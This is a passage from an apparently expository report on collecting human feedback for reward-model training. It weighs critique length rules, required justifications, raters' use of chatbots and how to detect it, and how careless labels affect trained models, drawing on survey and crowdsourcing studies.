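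Critiques in the multilingual group averaged 57 words, so many must have been close to the 50-word minimum, and their lengths varied enough that some were probably below it. Raters may therefore have treated the instructions as a target more than as a hard limit. All of HelpSteer3's raters were given the same range, so nobody can tell how long the critiques would have been without it, or how many of the 73 words are padding that a model might learn to copy.

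The fixed opening phrase was arguably more useful than the word count. It gave each critique a score on a five-point scale, and Wang and colleagues kept the three critiques of each response whose scores were closest. They dropped the response if those three scores still differed widely, because this usually meant that someone had missed or misunderstood something important.

A filter like this can discard the judgment of a careful rater who disagrees with the rest. With written critiques, the buyer can at least have someone read the outliers' reasons before discarding their critiques.

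Careless work can also be short. Some HelpSteer3 editors ignored the critiques and deleted text. A minimum length for edited responses would have made that harder, but it would also have hindered good editors, who on average shortened science responses and responses in languages other than English.

### When a minimum draws out more

A minimum length can work when a rater has noticed more than they would otherwise write down. Suppose the opening phrase takes five words and each fault takes 20 to describe properly. The table shows how much filler a rater would need under two different minimums.

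| Faults the rater has noticed | Words needed to describe them | Filler with a 25-word minimum | Filler with a 50-word minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 words | 45 words |
| 1 | 25 | None | 25 words |
| 2 | 45 | None | 5 words |
| 3 | 65 | None | None |

A programmer who has found three bugs might want to describe only one, in 25 words, and move on. Under a 50-word minimum, the programmer has to write 25 more. Describing the other bugs is about as easy as making up filler, so the buyer will probably learn about at least one more.

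A rater who has noticed only one fault would have to reread the response to find another. If this rater can write 10 useful words or 40 words of filler a minute, as in the earlier example about pay, the missing 25 words take two and a half minutes of honest work or less than 40 seconds of padding. A piece rate makes padding even more tempting.

Minimum lengths make the most sense for long responses with many findable faults and for raters who are skilled but brief. They make the least sense when the response has no faults. An honest rater can fill the space with praise, which does little harm. Another might complain that a correct two-sentence answer about the boiling point of water on Everest "could mention how weather affects the boiling point". The complaint is true, but an editor who acts on it may make a good answer worse.

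Wang and colleagues avoided some of this damage by not sending responses for editing if most raters had called them perfectly helpful. They also left out responses that most raters had called not helpful, because an editor would have had to rewrite them from scratch. Buyers can apply a similar rule earlier by waiving the minimum length whenever a rater chooses "perfectly helpful". Some raters will then choose it to save time, so the buyer would have to check a sample of those ratings.

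Scheurer and colleagues wanted people to describe only a summary's most important shortcoming. They set no minimum length and no other restrictions on how people wrote about it. A complete critique could be as short as the nine words "It leaves out that he has already moved out" (an invented example).

A 50-word minimum would have been unreasonable here, because raters would have had to write more about one flaw in a summary than they could write in a whole summary. When the same raters wrote their own ideal summaries, they were limited to 48 tokens (the word fragments that language models read), or about 36 words.

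A model trained on rewrites based on the unrestricted critiques did about as well as one trained on human-written summaries, or better. This was partly due to how the researchers chose among five rewrites. The task was also much simpler than HelpSteer3's, with short posts, short summaries and one fault to report, so the result doesn't mean that a nine-word critique would be enough for a page of code.

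### Maximums and single faults

A tight maximum length gives raters no reason to pad their critiques and encourages them to decide what matters most. Asking for only one shortcoming has a similar effect and doesn't require counting words. The drawback is that the rater leaves out everything else.

Collecting several short critiques recovers some of what is missing. Suppose a response has two serious faults, and 60% of raters would name one as the most important while 40% would name the other. If three raters each report one fault, the chance that both faults appear is

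1 − 0.6³ − 0.4³ = 72%

This works less well for minor faults. If only one rater in ten would put a particular fault first, there is a 27% chance that at least one of three raters will mention it. A buyer who wants a complete list of bugs should therefore ask each rater for a list. Wang and colleagues argue for three critiques per response for a related reason, which is that people may notice different problems even when they agree on how helpful the response is.

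Short critiques can also make satisficing hard to detect. A rater has to look for every fault to name the most important one, but a rater who stops at the first spelling mistake will write a critique that is just as short and specific. The buyer can't tell these critiques apart without knowing what else was wrong with the response. Planting one serious error and one trivial error in the same response would expose raters who stop early.

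### Asking for particular pieces of information

A buyer can ask for specific content instead of a number of words. A form might have one box for the sentence that is wrong, another for what is wrong with it and a third for the correction. The 51-word critique of Response 2 contains none of this information, while the 14-word one contains most of it.

A dataset called ECQA provides some evidence for this approach. It uses the same questions as the later version of CoS-E, but its explanations cover why the correct answer is right and why each of the others is wrong. Sun and colleagues had people compare the two datasets on 120 questions. They found useful background knowledge in 86% of ECQA's explanations and 30% of CoS-E's. ECQA's creators were also more careful in other ways, which may explain some of the difference.

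Requiring specific content can also produce padding. One ECQA question asks in which island country ferrets are popular, and one of the wrong answers is "hutch". The explanation includes the sentence "Hutch is not country but type of cage." Each required field is in effect a small minimum length, and annotators will eventually have to fill one with something obvious.

Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend finding out how people naturally explain a task before deciding on a format. e-SNLI treated 56 common sentence patterns as uninformative and replaced explanations that matched them. The remaining explanations still largely followed 28 other patterns, because there are a limited number of ways to explain why two sentences contradict each other. If a pilot shows that good critiques of code usually name a line, a failure and a fix, it makes sense to ask for those. Critiques of short stories may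 have no such pattern, and requiring three fixed parts could make them worse.

A consistent format also makes critiques easier to process. In earlier work, Scheurer and some of the same colleagues wrote the critiques themselves and could pick good rewrites by choosing the one worded most like the critique. With critiques from many different raters, this method did no better than choosing at random, which they attributed to the greater variety of the critiques.

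Any structured form needs a "no fault" option, since raters who have to fill in the boxes may invent a fault. Lazy raters will use the option to skip work, so the buyer should hide some responses with planted errors among the rest. If a careful rater finds 80% of such errors, the chance of missing five in a row is about one in 3,000, so a rater who reports "no fault" on all five probably isn't checking.

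## Asking raters to justify their choices

A buyer might require reasons that nobody will ever read, because having to give a reason could change the choice itself.

Raters who have to explain their choices may read more closely, which is called the accountability effect. On the Everest item, a rater about to pick the friendly Response 2 might look for something in it to praise and notice that 100 °C can't be right.

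Raters may instead pick whichever answer is easiest to explain. A rater who suspects that 100 °C is wrong would have to look it up before saying so, whereas "Response 2 is more detailed" is true and takes five seconds to write. This burden effect is likely to be stronger when the buyer wants an explanation for only some answers.

### Copying out the evidence

The best evidence for accountability comes from people judging whether web pages are relevant to a search. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016) had Mechanical Turk workers rate 700 pages on a four-point scale from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". Workers only rated the page in one version of the task, while in the other they also had to copy two or three sentences from it that supported their rating. Both versions paid five cents and had five workers judge each page. The researchers then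 checked the workers' judgments of whether each page was relevant against the official ones from TREC, a US program for evaluating search engines.

| | Rating only | Rating and excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one worker | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy of five workers combined | 86% | 92% |
| Agreement between workers (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Average time for experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

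These figures don't depend on what the excerpts said, so the ratings themselves improved. The improvement is large. One of the researchers judged 200 of the pages without seeing the official verdicts and matched them 95% of the time. If careful workers could do as well and careless ones flipped a coin, the rise from 65% to 80% would mean that the share of careful judgments doubled, from a third to two thirds.

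McDonnell and colleagues suggest that finding a plausible excerpt for a random answer takes about as much work as doing the task honestly, and that workers expect buyers to check excerpts. They did not test either explanation directly.

Another explanation is that the two versions attracted different people. In a longer account of the experiment, *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that some workers may have avoided or abandoned the version with excerpts because it looked slower for the same pay. The workers who stayed may have been more conscientious. Experience doesn't seem to explain the difference. In the surviving part of the data, accuracy was about 13 points higher with excerpts among workers who had done fewer than 20 tasks, and about 15 points higher among the rest.

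The two extra seconds apply to the 8% of workers who completed at least 20 tasks and who did about half the work. Newcomers took longer. In an earlier study by Omar Zaidan and colleagues, three trusted annotators took twice as long when they had to highlight the words that supported their verdicts on movie reviews.

Still, the excerpts were good value here. Three ratings with excerpts cost 15 cents and had a combined accuracy of nearly 90%, while five ratings without excerpts cost 25 cents and had a combined accuracy of 86%.

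Kutlu and colleagues describe two studies with less encouraging results. In 2017, Chang and colleagues found that merely collecting written justifications did not make image labels more accurate. In 2016, Ryan Drapeau and colleagues found that workers became more accurate when they justified their answers and then reconsidered them, but that spending the same money on extra labels helped more. Both studies let workers write whatever they liked, which is harder to check than an excerpt.

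### Reasons that fit any question

*What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) tested written justifications in a randomized trial. Mechanical Turk workers read passages and wrote multiple-choice questions about them. One group did only this. A second group also wrote one to three sentences about each question, explaining how to reach the answer and what made the question challenging. Two more groups received training and several rounds of feedback. The feedback came from experts in one group and mostly from other workers in the other. Only the best writers in these two groups went on to the final round.

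The researchers wanted questions that people can answer and language models can't, so they measured difficulty as the gap between human and model accuracy, focusing on questions whose answers people agreed on. When agreement was unanimous, the gap for one of the two models was 7.0 percentage points without justifications, 5.5 with them and 13.9 with expert feedback. Asking for justifications therefore didn't make the questions harder, but it raised the cost per question from $1.75 to $2.

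The researchers read 100 of the justifications and found that about 48 were duplicates or near-duplicates, nearly all of them trivial. One was "Good and deep knowledge is needed to answer this question". Like the sentence about rivers in CoS-E, it could go under any question.

This doesn't contradict the web page experiment, because a question's difficulty is different from the accuracy of its marked answer. "What color is the car?" may be very easy, but its writer can still have marked the right answer. Having to explain that answer might lead the writer to check it without making the question any harder.

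Two other results from the trial, one against requiring justifications and one in favor, are closer to what a buyer of preference labels cares about. The researchers discarded questions that other workers called invalid or couldn't agree on. Their counts imply that they discarded 4.2% of questions from the plain group and 6.3% from the group that wrote justifications, a difference that a few careless writers could account for. The justification group's questions seem to have been harder to answer by guessing. A model that saw the passage and the answer options, but not the question, chose correctly 58% of the time for that group and 70% for the plain group.

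Nobody in the trial earned more for a good justification or lost work for a bad one. Nangia and colleagues acknowledge that justifications might work better if buyers screened out people who wrote trivial ones. Without screening, a worker soon learns that a trivial justification such as "good and deep knowledge" is acceptable, and is no longer accountable to anyone.

### Defending an answer to someone who disagrees

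Raters who have to defend an answer to someone who disagrees can't rely on a stock sentence. Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) built a system called *Cicero* that pairs workers who have given different answers, lets them argue by text chat, and allows them to change their minds. In the first test, workers decided whether a sentence showed that someone had lived in a particular place. The rules were subtle. For instance, a national official counted as living in the country, but a city official didn't necessarily count as living in the city.

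Workers' average accuracy on 23 hard questions rose by 16.7 percentage points after the discussions. In a comparison group, workers who read a written argument for the opposite answer improved by 6.8 points. In a second test, a word puzzle with many possible answers, discussion raised accuracy from 66.7% to 98.8%. The samples were small, with 12 people in the comparison group and another 12 in the puzzle test. Discussions also took much longer, averaging 225 seconds of each worker's time in the first test, compared with 14 seconds for reading an argument and reconsidering.

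These gains are improvements on answers that workers had already given, so they don't show that having to give a reason makes people choose better. When workers in the first test changed their answers, it was usually because their partner's argument had convinced them.

The workers' first answers, given before the arguments began, are more informative about accountability. Workers in the discussion group had to justify every first answer, while those in the comparison group had to justify one only when nobody else had yet given the same answer. The two groups' first answers did not differ significantly in accuracy. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit, and all the workers had already passed a test, so there may have been few careless workers for the requirement to improve.

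Having raters argue would suit the Everest comparison, because one rater can point out the effect of low air pressure and the other can check it. If they argued over two decent poems, the result would mostly show which rater is more persuasive, and the buyer would lose two independent opinions. Chen and colleagues themselves suggest that for ordinary training data, collecting more labels, even if they are less accurate, may be cheaper.

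### How survey respondents learn to say no

The clearest evidence for the burden effect comes from filter questions in surveys, whose answers determine whether the respondent gets further questions. For example, people who say they bought a coat last month might then have to say where they bought it, what it cost and how they paid.

A survey can ask follow-up questions immediately after each filter question (the interleafed format) or ask all the filter questions first (the grouped format). People usually say "yes" to filter questions less often in the interleafed format. The likely explanation is motivated misreporting, in which respondents notice that "yes" leads to more questions and start saying "no" to shorten the survey.

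In *The effects of asking filter questions in interleafed versus grouped format* (2011), Kreuter and colleagues compared the two formats mostly on topics that weren't sensitive, so that embarrassment couldn't easily explain the difference in results. The difference grew as people went through more filters and was larger when the follow-up questions were harder. Both patterns make sense if people are learning to avoid work.

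However, the grouped format could also produce too many yeses, since some people tend to agree with whatever they are asked. *Assessing the mechanisms of misreporting to filter questions in surveys* (Eckman, Kreuter and colleagues, 2014) compared telephone survey answers with administrative records. It found strong support for motivated misreporting and less for people agreeing too readily. The grouped answers were more accurate, although the misreporting did not always occur. A check of some answers in the 2011 experiment had found no sign that grouping reduced errors.

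### Comments only for low scores

No published study of preference data seems to have tested whether raters misreport to avoid writing comments. The survey research suggests that they might, especially since raters have more to gain from misreporting than most survey respondents do.

Suppose a rater scores responses from 1 to 5 and has to write a comment for any score below 3. If the comment takes 45 seconds, it costs a rater who could earn $15 an hour about 19 cents, which is most of a 25-cent piece rate. The rater can avoid the comment without giving a clearly false score by rounding up to 3 whenever a response falls between a 2 and a 3.

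If 30% of responses deserve a low score and raters avoid a third of the comments by scoring higher, the buyer will record low scores for only 20%. Adding more raters won't correct this because they all have a reason to err in the same direction. The missing low scores will probably be for the faults that are hardest to describe, so a reward model trained on these scores might learn to penalize a wrong temperature but not a misleading emphasis. Raters also learn to avoid comments over time, and a buyer who tracks scores could mistake this change for an improvement in the model.

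The same problem arises when an interface suggests a label and asks for a comment only from raters who disagree. Even when no comment is required, agreeing usually takes less work. In *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021), domain experts could accept a suggested label with a single click, and the median user accepted wrong labels 17% of the time. But people may accept a wrong suggestion because they trust it. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter note that survey respondents who see their answer from a previous round also tend to say it still applies.

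In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, everyone saw AI suggestions, but only some participants had to correct the errors they flagged. This helps to separate the effect of trust in the AI from the effect of extra work. Participants who had to make corrections missed more errors, but they also wrongly changed fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The extra work seems to have discouraged them from flagging figures, whether or not the figures were wrong.

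A buyer might accept that tradeoff if false alarms are expensive. It is worse for preference data, where one of the main reasons to pay people is to catch mistakes that an AI missed.

### Asking for reasons without favoring an answer

The simplest remedy is to require the same work after every answer. HelpSteer3-Preference did this by asking for a short justification whichever response the rater preferred. Kutlu and colleagues considered requiring excerpts only for relevant pages, since a single sentence can show that a page is relevant but not that it is irrelevant. They decided against it because "not relevant" would have become the easier answer.

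They also had other workers review a first worker's rating and excerpt and explain why they agreed or disagreed. Agreeing and disagreeing both required an explanation, so reviewers had little reason to approve mistakes. The first workers were right 78% of the time, and combining each rating with those of four reviewers raised accuracy to 96%.

Justifications of the same length don't always take the same amount of work, though. Some workers who found a page irrelevant entered "N/A" as their excerpt. Raters comparing chatbot answers have the same difficulty with omissions, because they can't quote a missing safety warning the way they can quote a wrong temperature. Kutlu and colleagues describe a later project on Arabic web pages that dealt with this by letting assessors choose from a list of reasons when a page was irrelevant, or write their own if none applied. A preference form could similarly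 offer "leaves out something important" as a reason.

A cheaper option is to ask for reasons on a random subset of comparisons. The software might wait until the rater has chosen and then request a reason for one comparison in five, whatever the choice was, so that no answer leads to more work than another on average. If a reason takes 30 seconds and raters earn $15 an hour, explaining all 600 comparisons in a project costs $75, while explaining a fifth of them costs $15. If raters can change their choice when asked for a reason, the software should keep both the original and the revised choice, because some raters will switch to whatever is easier to defend.

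Raters may be less careful if they expect to explain only one choice in five. A buyer could measure the effect of this expectation by telling raters in advance, on a random half of the comparisons, that they will have to give a reason. If raters do no better on the gold questions in that half than in the other half, the buyer can stop paying for reasons it doesn't intend to read.

Asking for all the choices first and the reasons afterwards, as in the grouped format of surveys, is less promising. Raters would have to reread the responses, and anyone working on a project for several days would know by the second batch which choices lead to comments. In the 2011 survey experiment, respondents also left more follow-up questions unanswered in the grouped format.

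Highlighting a passage should usually be quicker than writing, and a rater can't paste in a stock phrase. But the buyer's choice of what raters must highlight can affect their judgment. Kutlu and colleagues asked for whole sentences partly because they feared that asking for keywords would lead workers to mark any page as relevant if it contained the search terms. Highlighting also doesn't guarantee care. CoS-E's workers had to highlight words, and many still wrote nonsense.

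When McDonnell and colleagues dropped labels whose highlighted passage differed from everyone else's, the accuracy of five combined ratings rose from 92% to 96%. But the same kind of filter reduced accuracy in *Crowd vs. Expert* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2018), a larger study with about 25,000 judgments. On preference data, this filter, like others that remove outliers, could also discard the label of the one rater who noticed a fault.

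## Feedback written by chatbots

Minimum lengths, required reasons and grammar checks work only when acceptable text takes some effort to write. A careless rater once had to type 50 words of filler to meet a 50-word minimum. A chatbot can now write 50 grammatical words about almost any response, including a plausible reason, in a few seconds.

### What 50 words cost

Suppose a buyer pays $1.25 for a critique of at least 50 words, and a rater takes 20 seconds to copy a response into a chatbot and paste back a critique. The table uses the writing speeds from the earlier examples, 10 useful words or 40 words of filler a minute. It excludes reading time, which a rater who pastes can skip.

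| How the rater produces 50 words | Time | Earnings at $1.25 a critique | Earnings on an hourly wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes something useful | 5 minutes | $15 an hour | $15 an hour |
| Types filler | 75 seconds | $60 an hour | $15 an hour |
| Pastes from a chatbot | 20 seconds | $225 an hour | $15 an hour |

Now that raters can paste critiques from a chatbot, a longer minimum length mainly burdens those who write their own. If the buyer raises the minimum to 100 words, an honest critique takes ten minutes and filler takes two and a half, but pasting still takes 20 seconds. If the buyer also doubles the fee to be fair to honest raters, a rater who pastes earns $450 an hour.

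A rater who is paid by the hour and has to write 12 critiques an hour can paste them all from a chatbot in four minutes and spend the other 56 on something else, such as a second job.

Pasting from a chatbot doesn't always save time, though. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people on Prolific and Mechanical Turk about drones and privacy. People they suspected of using a chatbot took a median of about ten minutes, compared with about six for everyone else, although the difference was not statistically significant. The suspected users may also have been doing other things, or using the chatbot mainly to avoid thinking. A buyer who looks only for unusually fast work could miss them.

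### How common it is

The early estimates of chatbot use come from summarization, a task well suited to chatbots. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarize research abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, gave a similar task to 168 Prolific workers in July 2023 and estimated that about a third had used one.

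In a survey of about 800 Prolific users, published in 2025 by Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, 34% said they had used language models to help answer open-ended survey questions. According to Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, fewer than 10% did so very frequently, so chatbots probably helped with well under 34% of the answers.

But asking workers whether they used a chatbot misses some who did, and so does looking for signs of it. In a second experiment, Veselovsky and colleagues caught 31 workers who had finished impossibly fast or pasted in stray text from ChatGPT's web page. Only 11 of them said they had used ChatGPT. Another 31 workers said they had, though neither these clues nor the classifier had identified them.

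*Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (Zhang, Katoh and Pei, 2025) used GPT-3.5 to judge whether a chatbot had written the answers to open questions in seven surveys. It flagged an average of 31% of answers in three surveys from 2023 and 2024, ranging from 18% to 49%. It also flagged 6% in four surveys from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so some of the later flags were presumably false alarms too. Other answers almost certainly came from chatbots, including one that said it couldn't help without seeing the question.

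Xu and Malkin made the newest measurements, in July and August 2025. They flagged anyone who both copied survey text and pasted in outside text, pasted an answer to every open question, or admitted to using AI. This flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 84% of 49 people on Mechanical Turk who took the same survey. The Prolific figure is only four people, so the true rate there could be from about 2% to 19%. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, which suggests some of them were working together or a few people ran several accounts.

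*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiences of 100 researchers who had paid online workers for written answers. Of these, 44 had noticed chatbot-written text in their data, but this gives little indication of how many workers submitted it. Unusually fast work had alerted 28 of the 44, although Xu and Malkin's timings suggest that speed is an unreliable clue.

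None of these figures comes from people paid to give AI developers feedback. The evidence about those people is anecdotal. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* describes internal documents that *Inc.* magazine obtained about Scale AI's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. They listed "GPT-generated thought processes" among the spam that contributors submitted. Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said it had safeguards to remove spam before anything reached customers.

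Professional raters could use chatbots more or less often than survey respondents do. They risk losing a longer-lasting job if a vendor catches them, but they also write far more text, which gives them more reason to use a chatbot.

### Polishing, borrowing and automating

A rater who spots the mistake in the Everest comparison might type "wrong temp, thats sea level" and ask a chatbot to turn it into a proper sentence. Another might paste in both responses and ask the chatbot which is better. A third might have a software agent do the whole job and never see the comparison.

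Using a chatbot to polish feedback usually harms its quality least, because the judgment is still the rater's. It can help someone who knows the subject well but writes poor English. In Zhang, Xu and Alvero's survey, people most often said they used AI because they needed help expressing their thoughts.

Even polishing can change what someone meant. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three language models edit essays about self-driving cars that 86 students had written in 2021. One student argued that America might not be ready for the cars because their benefits didn't outweigh their drawbacks. A model instructed to correct only the grammar switched the two, so that the drawbacks didn't outweigh the benefits, yet it kept the conclusion that America wasn't ready. The study used small, cheap models, and today's best ones may edit more faithfully.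 A buyer who allows polishing can guard against such mistakes by also collecting the rater's rough note.

Raters do more damage when they take their opinions from a chatbot, because the buyer pays for a person's judgment and receives a model's. The label may still be accurate. Most chatbots would presumably correctly say that water doesn't boil at 100 °C on Everest, which a careless rater might not check. But the buyer could have asked the chatbot directly for a fraction of a cent, and no longer has an independent check on the chatbot's answers.

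The loss grows when several raters use the same chatbot. If a third of raters did so and always got the same answer from it, they would form a majority on 21% of five-person panels, and the chatbot alone would decide those labels. A filter that keeps the three closest judgments would give the chatbot even more influence, since identical answers are the closest possible. For a choice between two poems, the buyer wouldn't gain any accuracy to offset the loss.

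Chatbot answers can also look better than human ones. When Xu and Malkin asked how drone operators should handle people's data, suspected chatbot answers had a median of 31 words and four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for the others. A buyer who judged answers by length or number of distinct points would have preferred the suspected ones. But 30% of the other answers included a request to delete the data, compared with 11% of the suspected ones. The suspected answers were also more similar to each other.

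Abdulhai and colleagues found another sign of lost opinions when they asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness. Heavy use of a chatbot was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. The researchers randomly decided who could use the chatbot but not who used it heavily, so some heavy users may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

Academic peer reviews are a closer parallel to critiques. An analysis of reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference classified 21% as written or heavily edited by AI. Abdulhai and colleagues found that these reviews gave scores one point higher on average. They also put less weight on a paper's clarity and significance and more on whether others could reproduce or scale up the work. Reviewers who use chatbots may be more lenient anyway, so the chatbots may not have caused the whole difference. Still, a developer collecting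 critiques wouldn't want its criteria to change unintentionally.

When a rater automates the whole task, the feedback contains none of their own judgment. Velutharambath and colleagues warn that software agents can now complete entire surveys and pass standard quality checks.

### When people see a model's answer first

Some buyers deliberately show annotators a model's suggestions, hoping to save time. Experiments on this practice show more clearly how a model's opinion affects a person's, because the researchers know which annotators saw which suggestions.

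For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara recruited 410 people through Prolific to label excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, the excerpts were about health and vaccines, and the 20 possible labels included "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labeled each excerpt, either alone or with suggestions from GPT-4. The last row of the table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well GPT-4's labels matched the majority's.

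| | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's apparent performance | 0.47 | 0.79 |

People adopted the suggestions at similar rates whether or not they were told the suggestions came from AI. They felt more confident with the suggestions but didn't work faster, although an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were may explain some of the added time.

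The suggestions also raised the number of excerpts in which a majority of labelers found someone basing a vaccine decision on data, from four to 19. A health department could draw quite different conclusions from the two sets of labels.

GPT-4 may have been right about some of those excerpts, since the task was subjective and people working alone often disagreed. But its apparent performance rose by two thirds even though the model had not changed. Agreement between annotators rose for the same reason.

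On tasks with right answers, people often fail to notice when a model is wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants worked on 122 items on which a model had low confidence. Seeing the model's answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 46 items it got right, but made no significant difference on the 76 it got wrong. Participants adopted the model's wrong answers more than half the time.

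In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues found that raters who saw the assistant's verdict and reasoning did worse than unassisted raters on items the assistant had got wrong. Some other forms of help didn't have this effect. A rater who privately asks a chatbot which response is better will usually get a verdict with reasons, which is the riskier kind of help.

### Asking, blocking and detecting

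The best evidence on how to prevent workers from using language models comes from the second experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues. They randomly assigned 720 Prolific workers to nine versions of the summary task, which combined three kinds of request with three kinds of hurdle. The table shows their classifier's estimates of how much workers used language models.

| | No hurdle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
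|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Asked to use their own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Asked not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request combined with either hurdle cut estimated chatbot use by just over 40%. The request alone cut it only from 27.6% to 24.0%, so a written ban like HelpSteer3's probably needs another measure to support it. Showing text as an image is probably a weaker hurdle today, because chatbots can read images far more easily than in 2023.

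Summaries that the classifier attributed to AI kept 40% of the abstracts' important keywords, compared with 31% for those it attributed to people. Among the apparently human summaries, asking workers not to use AI reduced the share of keywords kept by 6.2%, perhaps because some workers who would otherwise have used a chatbot wrote hurried summaries of their own.

Xu and Malkin found a similar problem when they disabled pasting on Mechanical Turk. They estimate that at least 27.5% of participants still used a chatbot, compared with the 84% they flagged when pasting worked, though they had to use different clues. But 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in response to a question about data policies, because disabling pasting gave them no reason to think about the questions. A request not to use AI might have more effect on Prolific, where the number of suspected users fell from four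 in 50 to none, but that could easily be chance.

Xu and Malkin recommend letting raters paste text and recording when they do. Veselovsky and colleagues likewise point out that blocking pastes removes one of the best clues that a rater used a chatbot. Paste records can mislead if a rater drafts critiques in a word processor, so the buyer should ask raters to write directly in the form.

Text detectors are less reliable, especially when a model has only polished a person's answer. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) tested six detectors on short answers from three surveys, using a scale on which 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The best score for each survey was between 0.81 and 0.93 for answers a model had written from scratch, and between 0.64 and 0.74 for answers people had written and a model had polished.

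When few people cheat, false alarms can make up a large share of the critiques a detector flags. Suppose chatbots wrote 80 of 1,000 critiques, and a detector catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 6% of the rest. It will flag 64 chatbot critiques and 55 honest ones, so nearly half of its accusations will be false. Some detectors are much worse. When Zhang, Katoh and Pei used GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 as the detector, it flagged 42% of the answers from 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Even so, 44 researchers told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had seen chatbot text, and 17 of them had rejected workers' submissions because of it.

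Text detectors don't work on preference labels, which contain no text. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a peer prediction rule that gives raters credit only for agreement that a chatbot's answers don't explain. Ordinary attention checks may still catch some chatbot users, since 67% of Xu and Malkin's suspected chatbot users answered a simple comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the others.

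### Pay, clearer instructions and open assistance

No published experiment seems to have tested whether paying raters more, or by the hour, reduces chatbot use. Xu and Malkin compared a five-minute survey with a ten-minute one that paid twice as much. They suspected 8% of people in the short survey and 2% in the long one of using chatbots, so they found no sign that a modest amount of extra work leads people to use chatbots when pay rises with it.

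Clearer instructions may be a cheaper way to reduce chatbot use than better pay. Many of the chatbot users in Zhang, Xu and Alvero's survey said they used AI when they found the instructions unclear. Xu also notes that some survey software accepts voice recordings. Raters who could speak their critiques would have less need for a chatbot to tidy up their writing, though they could still read out a critique written by a chatbot.

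The buyer can also let raters use AI openly. Of the 120 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues when AI use was acceptable, 61 accepted it in some situations, most often for correcting grammar, and 14 said it was never acceptable. When use is open, the buyer can choose the tool and record what it contributed, which is impossible when raters hide their AI use.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models, provides some support for open assistance. Preference data that people curated with help from language models scored 87% and 77% on the project's two measures, compared with 81% and 76% for data from people working alone. The advantage was mainly on objective tasks such as maths and coding, where models with the right tools are good at checking answers.

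A sensible way to let raters use a chatbot would be to have them record their own choice, then show them the chatbot's view and let them revise. The buyer would keep both choices. The revised choice will probably be more accurate on a factual question, such as the boiling point of water on Everest. When raters compare two decent poems, the original choice is more valuable because the buyer is paying for a person's taste.

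## What careless feedback does to the trained model

Not every label needs to be right, because a reward model learns from thousands of them and random errors mostly cancel out. A rater who guesses, for example, favors no particular kind of response. Collecting more labels doesn't remove systematic errors, which consistently favor one kind of response, as when raters all prefer the longer one.

### How many careless raters match a careful one

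Suppose careful raters pick the better response 80% of the time and careless ones 65%, like the half-effort guesser described earlier. If three careless raters judge an item, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.65³ + 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 = 72%

Five careless raters reach 76% and seven reach 80%. Careful labels are therefore worth buying unless they cost more than about seven times as much as careless ones, which they usually won't. In the earlier example of hourly pay, a careful comparison costs 25 cents and seven quick, careless ones cost 44 cents. If the buyer pays 25 cents for every comparison, careful or not, seven careless ones cost $1.75.

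This calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently and that all items are equally hard. *CleanRM* (2026) argues that the second assumption is wrong for preference data, because some pairs have a clear winner and others involve a trade-off, such as between practical help and empathy. Suppose careless raters are right 80% of the time on half the items and 50% on the rest. They still average 65%, but a majority of seven reaches only 73%, because adding raters doesn't improve accuracy on the items where each rater is guessing.

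The calculation also treats each item separately, whereas a reward model pools what it learns across items. Suppose a careful rater prefers a response 50% of the time, but 55% of the time if it mentions air pressure. For a half-effort guesser, the rate rises to only 52.5%. Distinguishing 55% from 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 400 comparisons, while distinguishing 52.5% from 50% takes about 1,600. With pooling, a careful label is worth about four careless ones instead of seven.

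Most preference datasets have only one label per pair and rely on pooling. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that it takes 28 to 97 labels to estimate, to within ten percentage points, the share of people who prefer one response in a fairly close pair. Few buyers could afford that many labels for every pair.

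### Reversing labels on purpose

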